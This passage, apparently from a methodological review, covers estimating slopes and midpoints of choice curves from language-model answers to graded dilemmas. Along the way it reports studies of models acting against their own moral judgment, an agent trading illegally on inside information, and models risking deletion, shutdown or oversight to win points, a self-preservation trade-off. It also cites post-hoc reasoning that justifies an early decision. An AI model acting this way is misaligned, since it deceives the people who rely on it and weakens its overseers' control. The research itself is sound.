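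*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to testing the slope. It asked models what a person in a moral scenario should do and, separately, what the models themselves would do in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can enter a false waiting time to win a bonus that protects several jobs. Every scenario had a matching version without the pressure, so the design had two levels of temptation.

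After supervised fine-tuning, pressure widened the gap between judgment and action in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. DPO did not enlarge this effect. Reinforcement learning increased it slightly, but the increase was no longer clear after adjusting for the overall scale of the model's outputs. Reblitz-Richardson considers this consistent with sharpening. But the measure is the difference between acting and judging, so it can stay constant even if both curves become steeper.

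The same study compared two models post-trained from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Meta's version acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. The effect therefore depends on the particular post-training recipe, and comparing models only before and after training can hide large differences between developers.

Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found the firmest answers in closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests preference training as the reason for firmer answers. But these models also differ from the others in size, age and data.

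*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) asked four models each question 100 times at the same sampling temperature. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 100 times in 88% of the cases that set many people against few, but in only 44% of those that set young against old. Mistral Large did so least often on all three types of dilemma. A single degree of sharpness per model can't explain the differences within GPT-4o by itself. The term k_h/η can explain them, since k_h varies with the dilemma and η with the model, but they could also arise because the cases lie at different distances from the midpoint.

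*ABHBench* (2026) reports that models were more stable, and mostly more certain, on moral choices than on others. This difference would not arise if training multiplied all log-odds by the same factor, but it would if raters agreed more about moral questions than about other questions.

The prompt's format is a further complication. Chat models receive text wrapped in markers that show who is speaking, and base models usually don't. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers alone reduce the variety of answers, even at a high sampling temperature. The number-picking study used the chat format only for its tuned models, so some of the concentration it found may come from the format.

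### Unfinished training and inherited dispositions

The formula for k describes training that has reached its optimum, but real training often stops earlier. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised learning. In the worked example, a run that covered half the distance in log-odds would give a slope of 2.8 instead of 5.3. The curve would still be much steeper than the raters', but η alone would not be enough to calculate its slope.

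In Bhatia and colleagues' DPO runs, a lower η led to smaller changes in stance, even though lowering η moves the optimum further from the starting model. A likely reason is that DPO's learning signal is multiplied by η, so a low value also slows training. Under PPO, a higher η kept the model closer to its starting point, as expected.

The formula also assumes that the reward model has learned how people respond to the size of the stake. Few raters are likely to have compared answers to the same dilemma at $3,000 and at $4,000, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other material. It may have learned little more than a general preference for discretion, which would move the midpoint without changing the slope. With an open reward model, researchers can check this by scoring "keep" and "break" at each loss. The differences between the scores give the k_h used in training, which may be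 far from the slope of any human population.

A more philosophical objection is that a disposition can be the model's own even if it came from training. People get many of their firmest commitments from their upbringing, and we usually still consider those commitments their own. Huang's measure of decisiveness describes how a model behaves, for example that it reliably advises keeping the secret at $5,000 and breaking it at $7,000. Explaining how that behavior arose doesn't refute the measure.

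This reply works well against the claim that a trained slope isn't really the model's, but less well against the claim that the slope tells us nothing about the strength of the model's reasons. In the worked example, the raters' choices at $7,000 split 62 to 38 in favour of breaking the confidence and the model's split 99.7 to 0.3, but training has supplied no new argument about secrets. The extra firmness comes from dividing by η. Upbringing can also make people more certain than their evidence warrants, and we would discount their certainty for the same reason.

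### Following one model through its training

The most direct test would give the same graded dilemmas to checkpoints saved at different points in one model's training, which is possible with the Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 families. Researchers would ask the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and each later version about the secret at every loss from $0 to $10,000, then fit k and μ for each version. They should keep the wording fixed, run each version with and without the chat format where possible, and read the probabilities of "keep" and "break" directly from the model. None of the studies above raised a single stake step by step.

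The important comparison is between the version just before preference training and the one just after it.

| Slope | Midpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Moves towards the raters' midpoint | Training has amplified the raters' majority |
| Rises | Stays the same | Training has sharpened the existing leaning, perhaps through typicality bias |
| Stays the same | Moves | Training has shifted the default |
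| Stays the same | Stays the same | Any steepness comes from an earlier stage |

Researchers could also repeat the preference training with several values of η, always from the same checkpoint. If the derivation is right, a plot of the slope against 1/η is a straight line with intercept k_ref and gradient k_h. With the numbers used above, the slope would be 0.8 at η = 1, 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 5.3 at η = 0.1. Each run would have to continue until the log-odds stopped changing, because a low η could slow the training, and stopping early would then make the curve look less steep. A survey of the raters on the same dilemma would give an independent value of k_h to compare with the line's gradient.

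## Whether the slope reflects the judgment or the sampling of answers

A developer chooses the KL weight before releasing a model, but people who query the model afterwards can often choose the sampling temperature, which also changes the slope. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doesn't change what the model learned about secrets or losses, so if it makes the curve shallower, the slope can't measure the model's decisiveness or uncertainty without a correction. The correction is easy for one-word answers, but there may not be one for models that reason before they answer.

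### One-word answers

Just before a one-word answer, the model has a numerical score z for each word it could output. The software then draws a word with probability proportional to exp(z/T). In the odds of "break" against "keep", the other words cancel out, which leaves

log-odds at temperature T = (z(break) − z(keep))/T

At T = 1, and leaving lapses aside, this is the k(x − μ) of the choice curve. At any other temperature it is

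k(x − μ)/T = (k/T)(x − μ)

The slope becomes k/T and the midpoint stays at μ. As T approaches zero the slope grows without limit, so at T = 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring word, every curve is a step. For the gradual model, with k = 0.5 and μ = 5, the rule gives these figures:

| Temperature | Slope | "Break" at $3,000 | "Break" at $7,000 | Change in loss from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
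| 0 | step | 0% | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12% | 88% | $4,400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% | $8,800 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 38% | 62% | $17,600 |

The raw slope therefore depends on both the model and the sampling temperature T, but a researcher who knows T can multiply the fitted slope by T to recover the slope at T = 1. Models can also be compared directly when they are sampled at the same temperature, since the abrupt model is ten times as steep as the gradual one at every temperature above zero.

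The available data mostly agree with the rule. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used token scores to calculate how consistently five OpenAI models would answer a moral questionnaire at different temperatures. As a check, it also collected 50 repeated answers from some smaller models at T = 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these matched the calculated curves well. Consistency grew without limit as T fell towards zero, but the models' curves never crossed, so the same model was the most consistent at every temperature. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries in pairs. The model's overall rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 all correlated at 0.976 or more with its ranking at T = 1, as expected if temperature changes how often the model picks its preferred option but not which option it prefers.

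The rule assumes the software does nothing else to the probabilities, but many interfaces can discard unlikely words before the draw. If the software keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability, an answer with less than a 10% chance is never drawn, and the curve jumps to 0% at one end and 100% at the other. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) switched these filters off for the open-weight models he tested.

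In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always expressed indecision between the two patients at T = 2, which doesn't fit the rule. Under the rule, a higher temperature brings the shares of all the answers closer together, so it can't turn a rare answer into a nearly universal one. Something other than rescaling a single word's probabilities must have been involved.

### Reading the probabilities directly

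Researchers can avoid the random draw by reading the probability of each answer from the model, as Wasson and colleagues did. They labeled the options 1 and 2 so that a single token expressed the whole choice. For the hosted models, they set the temperature T to 1 to get unscaled probabilities.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, measured how much this saves. They asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers and neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, with 1,000 runs at each price. The model usually wrote a few words, such as "I would choose", before the brand. Sun and Zhang recorded the brand and the probability of each option at the point where the answer was decided. They call these probabilities "model belief", although strictly they are only the probabilities of words.

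At T = 1, counting answers and averaging token probabilities give the same choice share over many runs, because the software draws the deciding word in each run according to its probability. But that probability carries more information than a single answer. With 1,000 runs per price, both methods put the price slope at −0.463 per cent. With only one run per price, the estimates averaged −0.468 from token probabilities and −8.754 from counted answers. Single answers at each price often look like a clean switch, which makes the fitted slope enormous. To get within 10% of the true slope 95% of the time, Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with token probabilities and 93 with counted answers.

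Their data also show where the variation came from. If P is the overall share of one answer, then

P(1 − P) = average of b(1 − b) + variance of b

The first term on the right is the variance from sampling the deciding word, and the second is the variance from sampling everything before it. Averaged over the prices, the total variance for Pampers was 0.1109 and the variance of b was 0.0046, so about 4% of the variation came from the words before the brand and the rest from sampling the brand itself.

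When T isn't 1, this agreement is not guaranteed, even for token probabilities. Temperature also affects the words before the answer, and those words affect b. This matters little for GPT-4o, whose lead-ins are short, but it could matter more for a model that writes hundreds of words of reasoning before it answers.

### When the model reasons first

A model that has just written three paragraphs in favor of keeping the secret will almost certainly answer "keep". The probability b is then close to 0 or 1 in every run, and nearly all the variation comes from the reasoning. Reading token probabilities gives no more information per run than counting answers, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Reading them from only one run per stake would be misleading, because any model's curve would look extremely steep.

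The choice curve is now an average over lines of reasoning:

P(break) = Σ P(r) · P(break | r)

where r is a line of reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue for this reason that a single line of reasoning is not enough to understand a model's decision, and that researchers should resample the text from chosen points onwards.

Temperature changes P(r), so dividing the log-odds by T no longer gives the right answer. For example, at some loss the model might open its reasoning in one of three ways. It starts with the promise 60% of the time, and then always answers "keep". It starts with the third person's rent 20% of the time and with their children another 20%, and in both cases answers "break". At T = 1, it therefore answers "break" in 40% of runs. If each opening is one token and the rest of the text is fixed, T = 2 replaces the three probabilities with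 their square roots, rescaled to sum to 1, and the share of "break" rises to 54%. At T = 0.5, it falls to 18%.

The majority changed sides between T = 1 and T = 2, which couldn't happen if temperature only divided the slope k by T. "Break" gained because its support was split between two less likely openings, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more probable. So when a model reasons first, the temperature can move the midpoint as well as the slope, and multiplying the slope by T doesn't undo the change.

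### What happened when researchers varied the temperature

An appendix to the study by Libert and colleagues shows that the effects of temperature can vary. They gave seven models a published scenario in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information, and ran it 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Under the k/T rule, the share of illegal trades should be 0% or 100% at T = 0 and move steadily towards 50% as T rises, without crossing it.

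| Model | Share of runs with illegal trading | Can k/T explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% at every temperature | Yes, if the log-odds are far below zero |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 | Roughly |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | between 59% and 76%, falling slightly | Only the direction |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower | No |

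Qwen's curve comes closest to what the rule predicts. If its share is 30% at T = 0.7, the rule predicts 12% at T = 0.3 and 36% at T = 1. Its actual share had passed 16% by T = 0.3 and stayed near 30% up to T = 1. Under the rule, Mistral's share should have been close to 100% at the lowest temperatures. DeepSeek's tenfold rise is in the expected direction, but a share that starts below 50% shouldn't peak and then fall.

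Some of these mismatches could be noise, since repeated sets of 300 runs differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, about as much as chance alone would produce for shares near 50%. But the differences were no smaller at T = 0, where the rule allows no randomness, so hosted models don't produce a perfect step even there. There was also little reason to expect exact agreement, because the agent's reply is longer than one word.

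The temperature sweep used only one level of stakes, so it can't be used to estimate slopes, but it does show that temperature can greatly affect one model's answers and have no effect on another's. The three models at zero may have been so far from their midpoints that no temperature up to 1 would have changed their answers, in which case the stability of those answers is not evidence about their slopes.

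### Huang's control with open-weight models

Huang argues that the width s is a property of the model's judgment, not of the sampler. To test this, Huang compared the log-odds of sampled answers with the log-odds from token scores in two open-weight models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If the sampler works at T = 1, plotting the sampled log-odds against the token-score log-odds gives a line with a gradient of 1. Any other gradient implies an effective "readout" temperature of 1 divided by the gradient.

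| Model | Gradient (95% interval) | Readout temperature | s without reasoning | s with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 1.00 (0.98 to 1.02) | 1.00 | 0.295 | 0.129 |
| Qwen | 1.11 (1.08 to 1.14) | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.145 |

The difference between a temperature near 1 and a width near 0.3 proves little by itself, because s is in units of stance and T has no units. For a one-word answer, s is proportional to T. If each unit of stance adds a to the log-odds at T = 1, then s = T/a, and halving the temperature would halve s. The effect of reasoning is more informative. It roughly halved s in both models with the temperature unchanged, so s in these two models depends on something besides temperature.

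A lower s with reasoning may not mean firmer verdicts, because reasoning also changed the ratings that Huang used to calculate the stance θ. For Qwen, the spread of θ across equivalent questions fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Nemotron's ratings were bunched together without reasoning and were a poor guide to the order of the dilemmas, but they spread out with reasoning. Random errors in θ flatten any curve fitted against it, so better ratings would reduce s even if the verdicts were no firmer.

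The control also can't show whether the slope reflects judgment or sampling in hosted models. A user can request T = 1 but often can't see the token scores needed to check what the provider's software does. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed between June and August under the same model name. With reasoning off, one measure of its sensitivity to the order of options shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of its sensitivity to wording stayed at −0.273. Huang couldn't identify the cause.

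Models also don't always do the amount of reasoning requested. Sonnet 4.6's width was 0.20 with reasoning off, 0.21 at low effort, 0.18 with a budget of 8,000 tokens and 0.14 at maximum effort. The median number of reasoning tokens in these four settings was 0, 0, 7 and 656, so the width fell clearly only when the model reasoned at length, although the intervals overlap. The length of reasoning doesn't fully explain the change in width, since Claude Opus 5's width fell much further with a median of 191 reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.5's didn't fall at all with a median of 161.

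### Settling the question or committing early

When reasoning does steepen a curve, the model may have worked out which side is right, or it may have picked a side at the start and written a justification for it.

There is good evidence that models sometimes commit to an answer early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity and could predict whether a model would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found the same kind of early answer on some reasoning tasks, and *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that such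 early answers exist.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied models' decisions to refuse or comply with a request. It cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final responses from each partial text. In all four models tested, most segments of the reasoning had little effect on the decision. However, many of the requests may have been easy, and deciding early is not a flaw when the case is clear.

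Early commitment to an answer steepens the curve only if it happens before sampling begins. If the prompt alone fixes the decision, every run at a given loss ends the same way. But if the first few sampled words fix it, some runs commit to "keep" and others to "break", and the curve stays gradual even though the final answer in each run is nearly certain by the time the model gives it.

Some of Huang's results suggest that reasoning does more than justify a first impression. Qwen's ratings agreed better across wordings after reasoning, and in Opus 5 the pull towards "no" fell from 0.23 to 0.02 in units of stance. In Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the width of the fitted curve fell by more than half, but the pull of the wording fell almost in proportion. On an evenly balanced dilemma, the fitted curves imply 25% cost-benefit verdicts under "approve" and 75% under "oppose" without reasoning, and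 23% and 77% with it. Reasoning narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the wording matters, but did not reduce its effect on the closest ones.

Foster had six models play a game in which two players choose between two actions at the same time, and one of them wins more by matching the other. When the prizes were symmetric, neither action was better for that player. With reasoning, Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 1,438, and three hosted models did so in at least 348 of 360. Foster balanced the order of the actions, so the pooled share for each was still 50%. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose the first action only about 87% of the time in the version with $100 prizes. Reasoning therefore made its answers more consistent even though neither action was better.

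A second experiment suggests another way reasoning could steepen a curve. Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies with unequal probabilities. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points when it reasoned. If a model treated its own uncertainty the same way, it would answer "keep" in every run when it saw a 27% chance that breaking the confidence was right. The curve would become a step at $5,000 even though the model was no less uncertain.

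Reversing the order of the options can distinguish some of these cases. If a reasoning model switches abruptly at $5,000 whether "keep" or "break" comes first, the switch at least depends on the loss. If reversing the order moves the midpoint, the order determines the verdict at every loss between the two midpoints, however steep the curves are.

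## When a slope can be estimated from nearly deterministic answers

When a model switches abruptly, its answers may vary too little to determine a slope. Suppose a model answers "keep" all 50 times at every loss up to $5,000 and "break" all 50 times at every loss from $6,000 upwards. Statisticians call this pattern separation. The midpoint lies somewhere between $5,000 and $6,000 and the curve is steep, but the data can't determine how steep.

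### No finite best fit, but a lower bound

If the midpoint is $5,500, a curve with a slope k of 5 predicts exceptions in 7.6% of runs at each of the two neighbouring stakes, or about eight among the 100 answers there. The probability of getting exactly the 550 observed answers is then about 0.04%. It rises to 51% with a slope of 10 and 99.5% with a slope of 20. No finite k fits best, because each increase in k brings the predicted shares closer to the observed 0% and 100%, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it.

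The data still rule out shallow slopes. If the true rate of exceptions at a stake is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 runs is (1 − p)^50. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So zero exceptions put the error rate below about 5.8% at 95% confidence. The log-odds of 5.8% is about −2.79. Between the last "keep" stake and the first "break" stake, the log-odds must therefore climb from below −2.79 to above +2.79. If the two stakes are a distance h apart,

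k > (2 × 2.79)/h ≈ 5.6/h

This bound is approximate because the 95% holds for each stake separately, and considering both together would give a somewhat higher bound. The bound also applies only at the experiment's temperature, so separation at T = 0 gives no information about the slope at T = 1.

With stakes $1,000 apart, the slope is above 5.6 per thousand dollars. It could be 6 or 600.

### New stakes instead of more repeats

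With n runs per stake, the bound is roughly 2·ln(n/3)/h. Increasing n tenfold adds only 4.6/h to the bound, whereas halving h doubles it.

Suppose the true slope is 20 and the midpoint is $5,400. The model answers "break" in 0.03% of runs at $5,000 and in more than 99.99% at $6,000, so the original experiment will almost certainly show separation. A researcher who collects 100 more answers at those two stakes will probably see no exceptions and can raise the lower bound on the slope from 5.6 to 7.0.

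The researcher learns much more by collecting the same 100 answers at new stakes. At $5,500, the model answers "break" about 44 times in 50. One stake with mixed answers is not enough to estimate a finite slope, because a steeper curve through that point always fits the surrounding stakes with unanimous answers better. But at $5,250, halfway across the remaining gap, the model answers "break" about twice in 50. The log-odds rise from −3.18 to 1.99 over $250, which gives a slope of about 21 per thousand dollars, with a standard error of about 3. If the answers at both new stakes had been unanimous, the lower bound on the slope would have risen to 22.

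A finer grid may be unnecessary when a model answers in one word and its token probabilities are available. In this example, the log-odds are −8 at $5,000 and +12 at $6,000, so the slope is 20 per $1,000, even though sampled answers would almost never show an exception. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering.

### Where the slopes of −4.6 came from

Two of the fits that Mikaelson and colleagues published have this problem. For the clean switches of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the deletion scenario, the paper lists slopes of −4.61 and −4.63. (They are negative because the paper models the probability of taking the points, which falls as the risk rises.)

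The paper's stated method, ordinary maximum likelihood in the package statsmodels, can't have produced these numbers because it has no finite solution here. When the software reported a separation error, the researchers set the p-value to zero, but they don't explain how they obtained a slope.

A likely source is a penalty on large slopes. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used fitting routine, applies one by default. Instead of ℓ(k, μ) it maximises

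ℓ(k, μ) − k²/(2C)

with C = 1. For a clean switch midway between two ranks, with 50 runs at each rank, setting the derivative to zero gives

k = 50·[σ(−k/2) + 3σ(−3k/2) + 5σ(−5k/2) + …]

and the solution is k = 4.63. A switch between ranks 0 and 1, like that of Opus 4.1, has fewer ranks on one side and gives 4.61. In the repeat experiment with 10 runs per rank, the published slopes for the same two models are −2.54 and −2.68, and the penalised fit gives those values too. It also reproduces all four midpoints to two decimals. The paper doesn't mention scikit-learn, so this remains an inference, but it is hard to see how eight numbers would match by accident.

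A scikit-learn user found that their own program gave different results from scikit-learn's until they added the same penalty to it. In reply, Mueller (2019, *LogisticRegression*) pointed out that users can now switch the penalty off.

If the inference is right, the −4.6 comes almost entirely from the number of runs and the spacing of the ranks, and any model that switched cleanly in this design would get about the same figure. The change from 50 runs to 10 would also account for the whole difference between the two experiments, so that difference is not evidence that both models became much less steep when told that it was the final round.

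The published slopes are also too shallow for the data. At k = 4.63, about nine of the 100 answers at the two neighbouring ranks should have been exceptions. There were none, which would happen less than once in 10,000 experiments at that slope. The 50-run data support only the conclusion that the slope is steeper than 5.6 per rank in both models. Likewise, the switch points of 0.50 and 4.50 are just the midpoints of the gaps in which the models switched.

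The p-values are no more informative. In the final-round experiment, both models again switched cleanly, but the p-value is effectively zero for Opus and 0.998 for Sonnet. The test divides the slope by its standard error, which grows faster than the slope when the likelihood is nearly flat. For Sonnet, the software probably stopped at a large slope without reporting an error, so the test found no significant effect despite the perfect switch.

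### What a prior contributes

Fitting with the penalty k²/(2C) is equivalent to a Bayesian fit with a normal prior on the slope k, centred on zero with a standard deviation of √C. With C = 1, this amounts to being 95% sure, before seeing any answers, that the slope lies between about −2 and 2.

Such a belief hardly affects the estimated slope when the answers are mixed, but it determines the estimate under separation. The table gives the most probable slope per thousand dollars for the clean switch between $5,000 and $6,000 and for the gradual model's counts.

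| Prior standard deviation of k | Clean switch | Gradual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20.2 | 0.50 |

The estimated slope also depends on the unit used for the losses. If the researcher enters them in dollars rather than thousands of dollars and keeps C = 1, the prior allows slopes a thousand times as steep, and the estimate for the clean switch is 28.7 per thousand dollars.

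A full Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible slopes instead of a single value, which makes it easier to see how much the estimate depends on the prior. Under separation, the data mostly determine the lower end of the range, and the prior mostly determines the upper end. Researchers can check this by repeating the fit with a wider prior and seeing whether the upper end moves.

Priors are still legitimate. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, put priors on the threshold, the slope and the rates of guessing and lapsing, then find the most probable combination. A prior on the slope could come from other dilemmas on which the same model gave mixed answers. But the estimate would then partly describe those other dilemmas, so it would be weak evidence that this one is unusual.

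### A screen for predictable choices

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, dealt with a similar problem by not interpreting some of their estimates. In one study, two models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. The researchers fitted a choice curve to estimate loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A value of 1 means equal weight, and a standard estimate for people is about 2.25.

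Each model made 1,350 choices under each of three presentations of the task. When the fitted curve predicted at least 98% of the choices, Marks and Vollberg put the loss-aversion estimate in parentheses and advised readers not to interpret or cite it. This ruled out five of the six estimates. The remaining estimate was 1.007, for Kimi K2.5 with its own earlier ratings in the prompt, where the curve predicted 89% of choices.

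The excluded estimates look more precise than they are. In three of the five cases, which came from two different models, the choices were identical, and the fit put loss aversion at 1.106 with a 95% interval of 1.101 to 1.115. The models always bought when the possible gain exceeded the loss and never when the two were equal. Any loss aversion slightly above 1 would produce the same choices. The interval comes from refitting the curve to resampled sets of simulated participants, and every resample is as deterministic as the original data, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the choices determine loss aversion precisely.

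Marks and Vollberg also capped the steepness of the curve at 100. Where the fit predicted every choice correctly, a steeper curve would have fitted even better, so the steepness probably reached the cap. The loss-aversion estimate in those cases would then depend partly on the cap.

The 98% rule is cautious, as they acknowledge, and can exclude usable data. If a researcher tested the model whose slope is 20 at every $100 from $0 to $10,000, the curve would predict about 99% of its answers, because most stakes would be far from the midpoint. Yet with 50 runs per stake, the few stakes with mixed answers would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 5 either way. Counting those stakes is therefore more useful than the 98% rule for deciding whether a slope can be estimated.

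### Slopes that are too shallow or meaningless

Lapses cause the opposite error, a slope that is too low. Suppose the model in the clean switch example changes one of its 550 answers and says "keep" once at a loss of $10,000. A fit with no lapse rate now gives a finite slope of 4.7, below the bound of 5.6 that the neighbouring stakes imply. If the researcher lets the lapse rate vary, the stray answer counts as a lapse and the best-fitting slope is infinite again, so the bound is the right thing to report.

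Wichmann and Hill measured this bias in simulations with six stimulus levels, 120 to 960 trials in total and lapse rates of up to 5%. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow. With more trials, the bias stayed the same but the confidence intervals shrank, so at 960 trials the 95% interval often missed the true value. Fixing the rate at a small positive number worked only when that number was within about one percentage point of the true rate.

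Letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6% removed nearly all the bias with 480 trials or more, but with 120 trials the slopes came out slightly too steep. The 6% limit reflects what Wichmann and Hill expected of attentive human observers. A language model may ignore the stake more often than that, and then the limit would make the fitted slope too shallow.

A different problem arises when the midpoint falls outside the tested range, because the slope then depends on very few answers. When Mikaelson and colleagues threatened GPT-5 with a cut in computing capacity, it nearly always took the points. The fit gave a slope of −0.40 and a midpoint of 16.4, on a scale that ends at 10. These figures imply that GPT-5 declined the points in only about 11 of the 550 answers. The published p-value of 0.004 implies a 95% interval for the slope of roughly −0.13 to −0.67, a fivefold range. This interval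 also assumes no lapses, but a handful of stray answers at the higher ranks would produce much the same fit.

The fit can also return a precise slope that doesn't describe the model's behavior. Suppose a model always says "break" at losses of $3,000 to $5,000 and $8,000 to $10,000, and always says "keep" at the other losses. The best-fitting curve has a slope of 0.40 and a midpoint of about $4,400, close to the values for the gradual model. But this model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and its answers switch between "keep" and "break" three times as the loss increases.

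Something similar may have happened with Sonnet 4.5 and human oversight. The fitted slope is −0.43, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁸. The curve falls only from 84% to 7% over the tested ranks, while the share of the model's main answer reached both 0% and 100%. Mikaelson and colleagues classify the pattern as unstable, a label for series that reverse or change irregularly. The tiny p-value shows that the answers depend on the rank in some way, but it doesn't show that they follow the fitted curve.

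Wichmann and Hill recommend testing the fit by simulation. A researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted curve and checks whether the real answers lie further from the curve than the artificial ones do. In the example with three reversals, the curve predicts about 18 "break" answers in 50 at a loss of $3,000. The language model gave 50, and almost no simulated dataset would come close to that number.

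### Where to put the stakes

The best stakes depend on whether the researcher wants to estimate the slope or the midpoint. Leaving lapses aside, n runs at stake x add n·P(1 − P)·(x − μ)² to the information about the slope, and more information means a smaller error. The added information is zero at the midpoint, where curves of every slope predict 50%, and greatest where P is about 8% or 92%. Stakes where P is near 50% are the most useful for estimating the midpoint.

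For the gradual model, losses of about $200 and $9,800 are best for estimating the slope, so the original range suits it well. For the abrupt model, the best losses are about $4,520 and $5,480, and a grid in steps of $1,000 misses both. Because these values depend on the unknown curve, the experiment has to proceed in stages. The researcher first locates the switch with a coarse grid, then repeatedly halves the gap until the answers are mixed. Most of the remaining runs can then go on either side of the midpoint.

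Halving alone isn't enough to estimate the slope, because the runs would cluster near the midpoint, where they add little information about it. Kuss et al. (2005) advise against estimating a whole curve from trials chosen by an adaptive procedure designed to find a single point.

Estimating the lapse rate requires choices with stakes far from the midpoint. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a system to choose each new stimulus for a simulated observer according to which parameters it had to estimate. The system chose mostly stimuli near the threshold to estimate the threshold and slope, and very easy stimuli to estimate the guess and lapse rates. A mistake on a very easy stimulus is more likely to be a random error than a failure to tell the stimuli apart. An older method that targeted all four parameters at once estimated the guess and lapse rates less well, because it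 chose stimuli mainly to learn the threshold and slope, which were easier to learn.

Experiments with people can estimate the lapse rate with catch trials, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes as a fixed share of trials with an easy stimulus. Only half of lapses show up as errors, so at a lapse rate of 5%, 200 catch trials would produce about five errors, too few for a precise estimate.

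The catch stakes also have to be extreme enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on the easiest stimuli can come from too narrow a range of stimuli as well as from lapses. At a loss of $10,000, the gradual model still answers "keep" in 7.6% of runs even without lapses. At $30,000, that share would be below 0.001%, so almost any "keep" would be a lapse.

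## Whether slopes tell models and value pairs apart when midpoints do not

Even a well-estimated slope adds little if the midpoint already distinguishes the same models and dilemmas. The slope is most useful when two curves cross 50% at about the same stake but differ above and below that stake.

### Three curves that cross near rank 4

Three of the fitted curves from Mikaelson and colleagues' points game have midpoints close to 4 on the scale from 0 to 10. Each curve shows how a model's probability of taking the 3 points falls as the penalty grows. The table omits the slopes' minus signs.

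| Model and penalty | Midpoint | Slope per rank | Ranks needed to go from 90% to 10% | Takes the points at rank 1 | Takes the points at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, deletion | 3.89 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 94% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, oversight | 3.83 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 77% | 14% |
| GPT-5, deletion | 4.14 | 0.37 | 11.9 | 76% | 19% |

The three models have midpoints at about the same intensity, but GPT-5 chooses less consistently than GPT-4o on either side of the midpoint. At rank 1, GPT-5 gives up the points in about one run in four, and GPT-4o in one run in 17. At rank 8, GPT-5 still accepts the risk of deletion about one time in five, and GPT-4o one time in 50.

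The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.80 to 1.10 for GPT-4o's slope, 0.35 to 0.51 for Sonnet's and 0.30 to 0.44 for GPT-5's. GPT-4o's curve is clearly steeper than the other two, but the intervals for Sonnet and GPT-5 overlap too much to tell which of their curves is steeper.

These intervals assume that the answers follow the fitted curves, and Mikaelson and colleagues class all three transitions as unstable. A small chance reversal is enough for that label, so the label alone doesn't show that a fit is bad. Comparing the observed change in the shares with the change the curve predicts is more informative. The observed and predicted changes are 100 and 97 points for GPT-4o, 88 and 72 for GPT-5, and 100 and 77 for Sonnet, whose poor fit came up earlier. GPT-4o's row is therefore fairly trustworthy, GPT-5's probably understates how sharply its answers changed, and Sonnet's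 percentages are unreliable.

Two models that faced the same penalty, restricted capabilities, show a similar contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slope of 0.72 and a midpoint of 5.15, and Sonnet 4.5 has a slope of 2.77 and a midpoint of 4.58. At rank 7, the curves predict that Gemini takes the points 21% of the time and Sonnet about 0.1% of the time. Sonnet's transition is again labeled unstable, probably because at least one share moved the wrong way.

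Midpoints can also distinguish penalties when slopes do not. Sonnet 4.5's slopes for reduced computing capacity and for shutdown are almost identical, at 1.16 and 1.17, but its midpoints are 1.42 and 2.99.

### Slopes in different units

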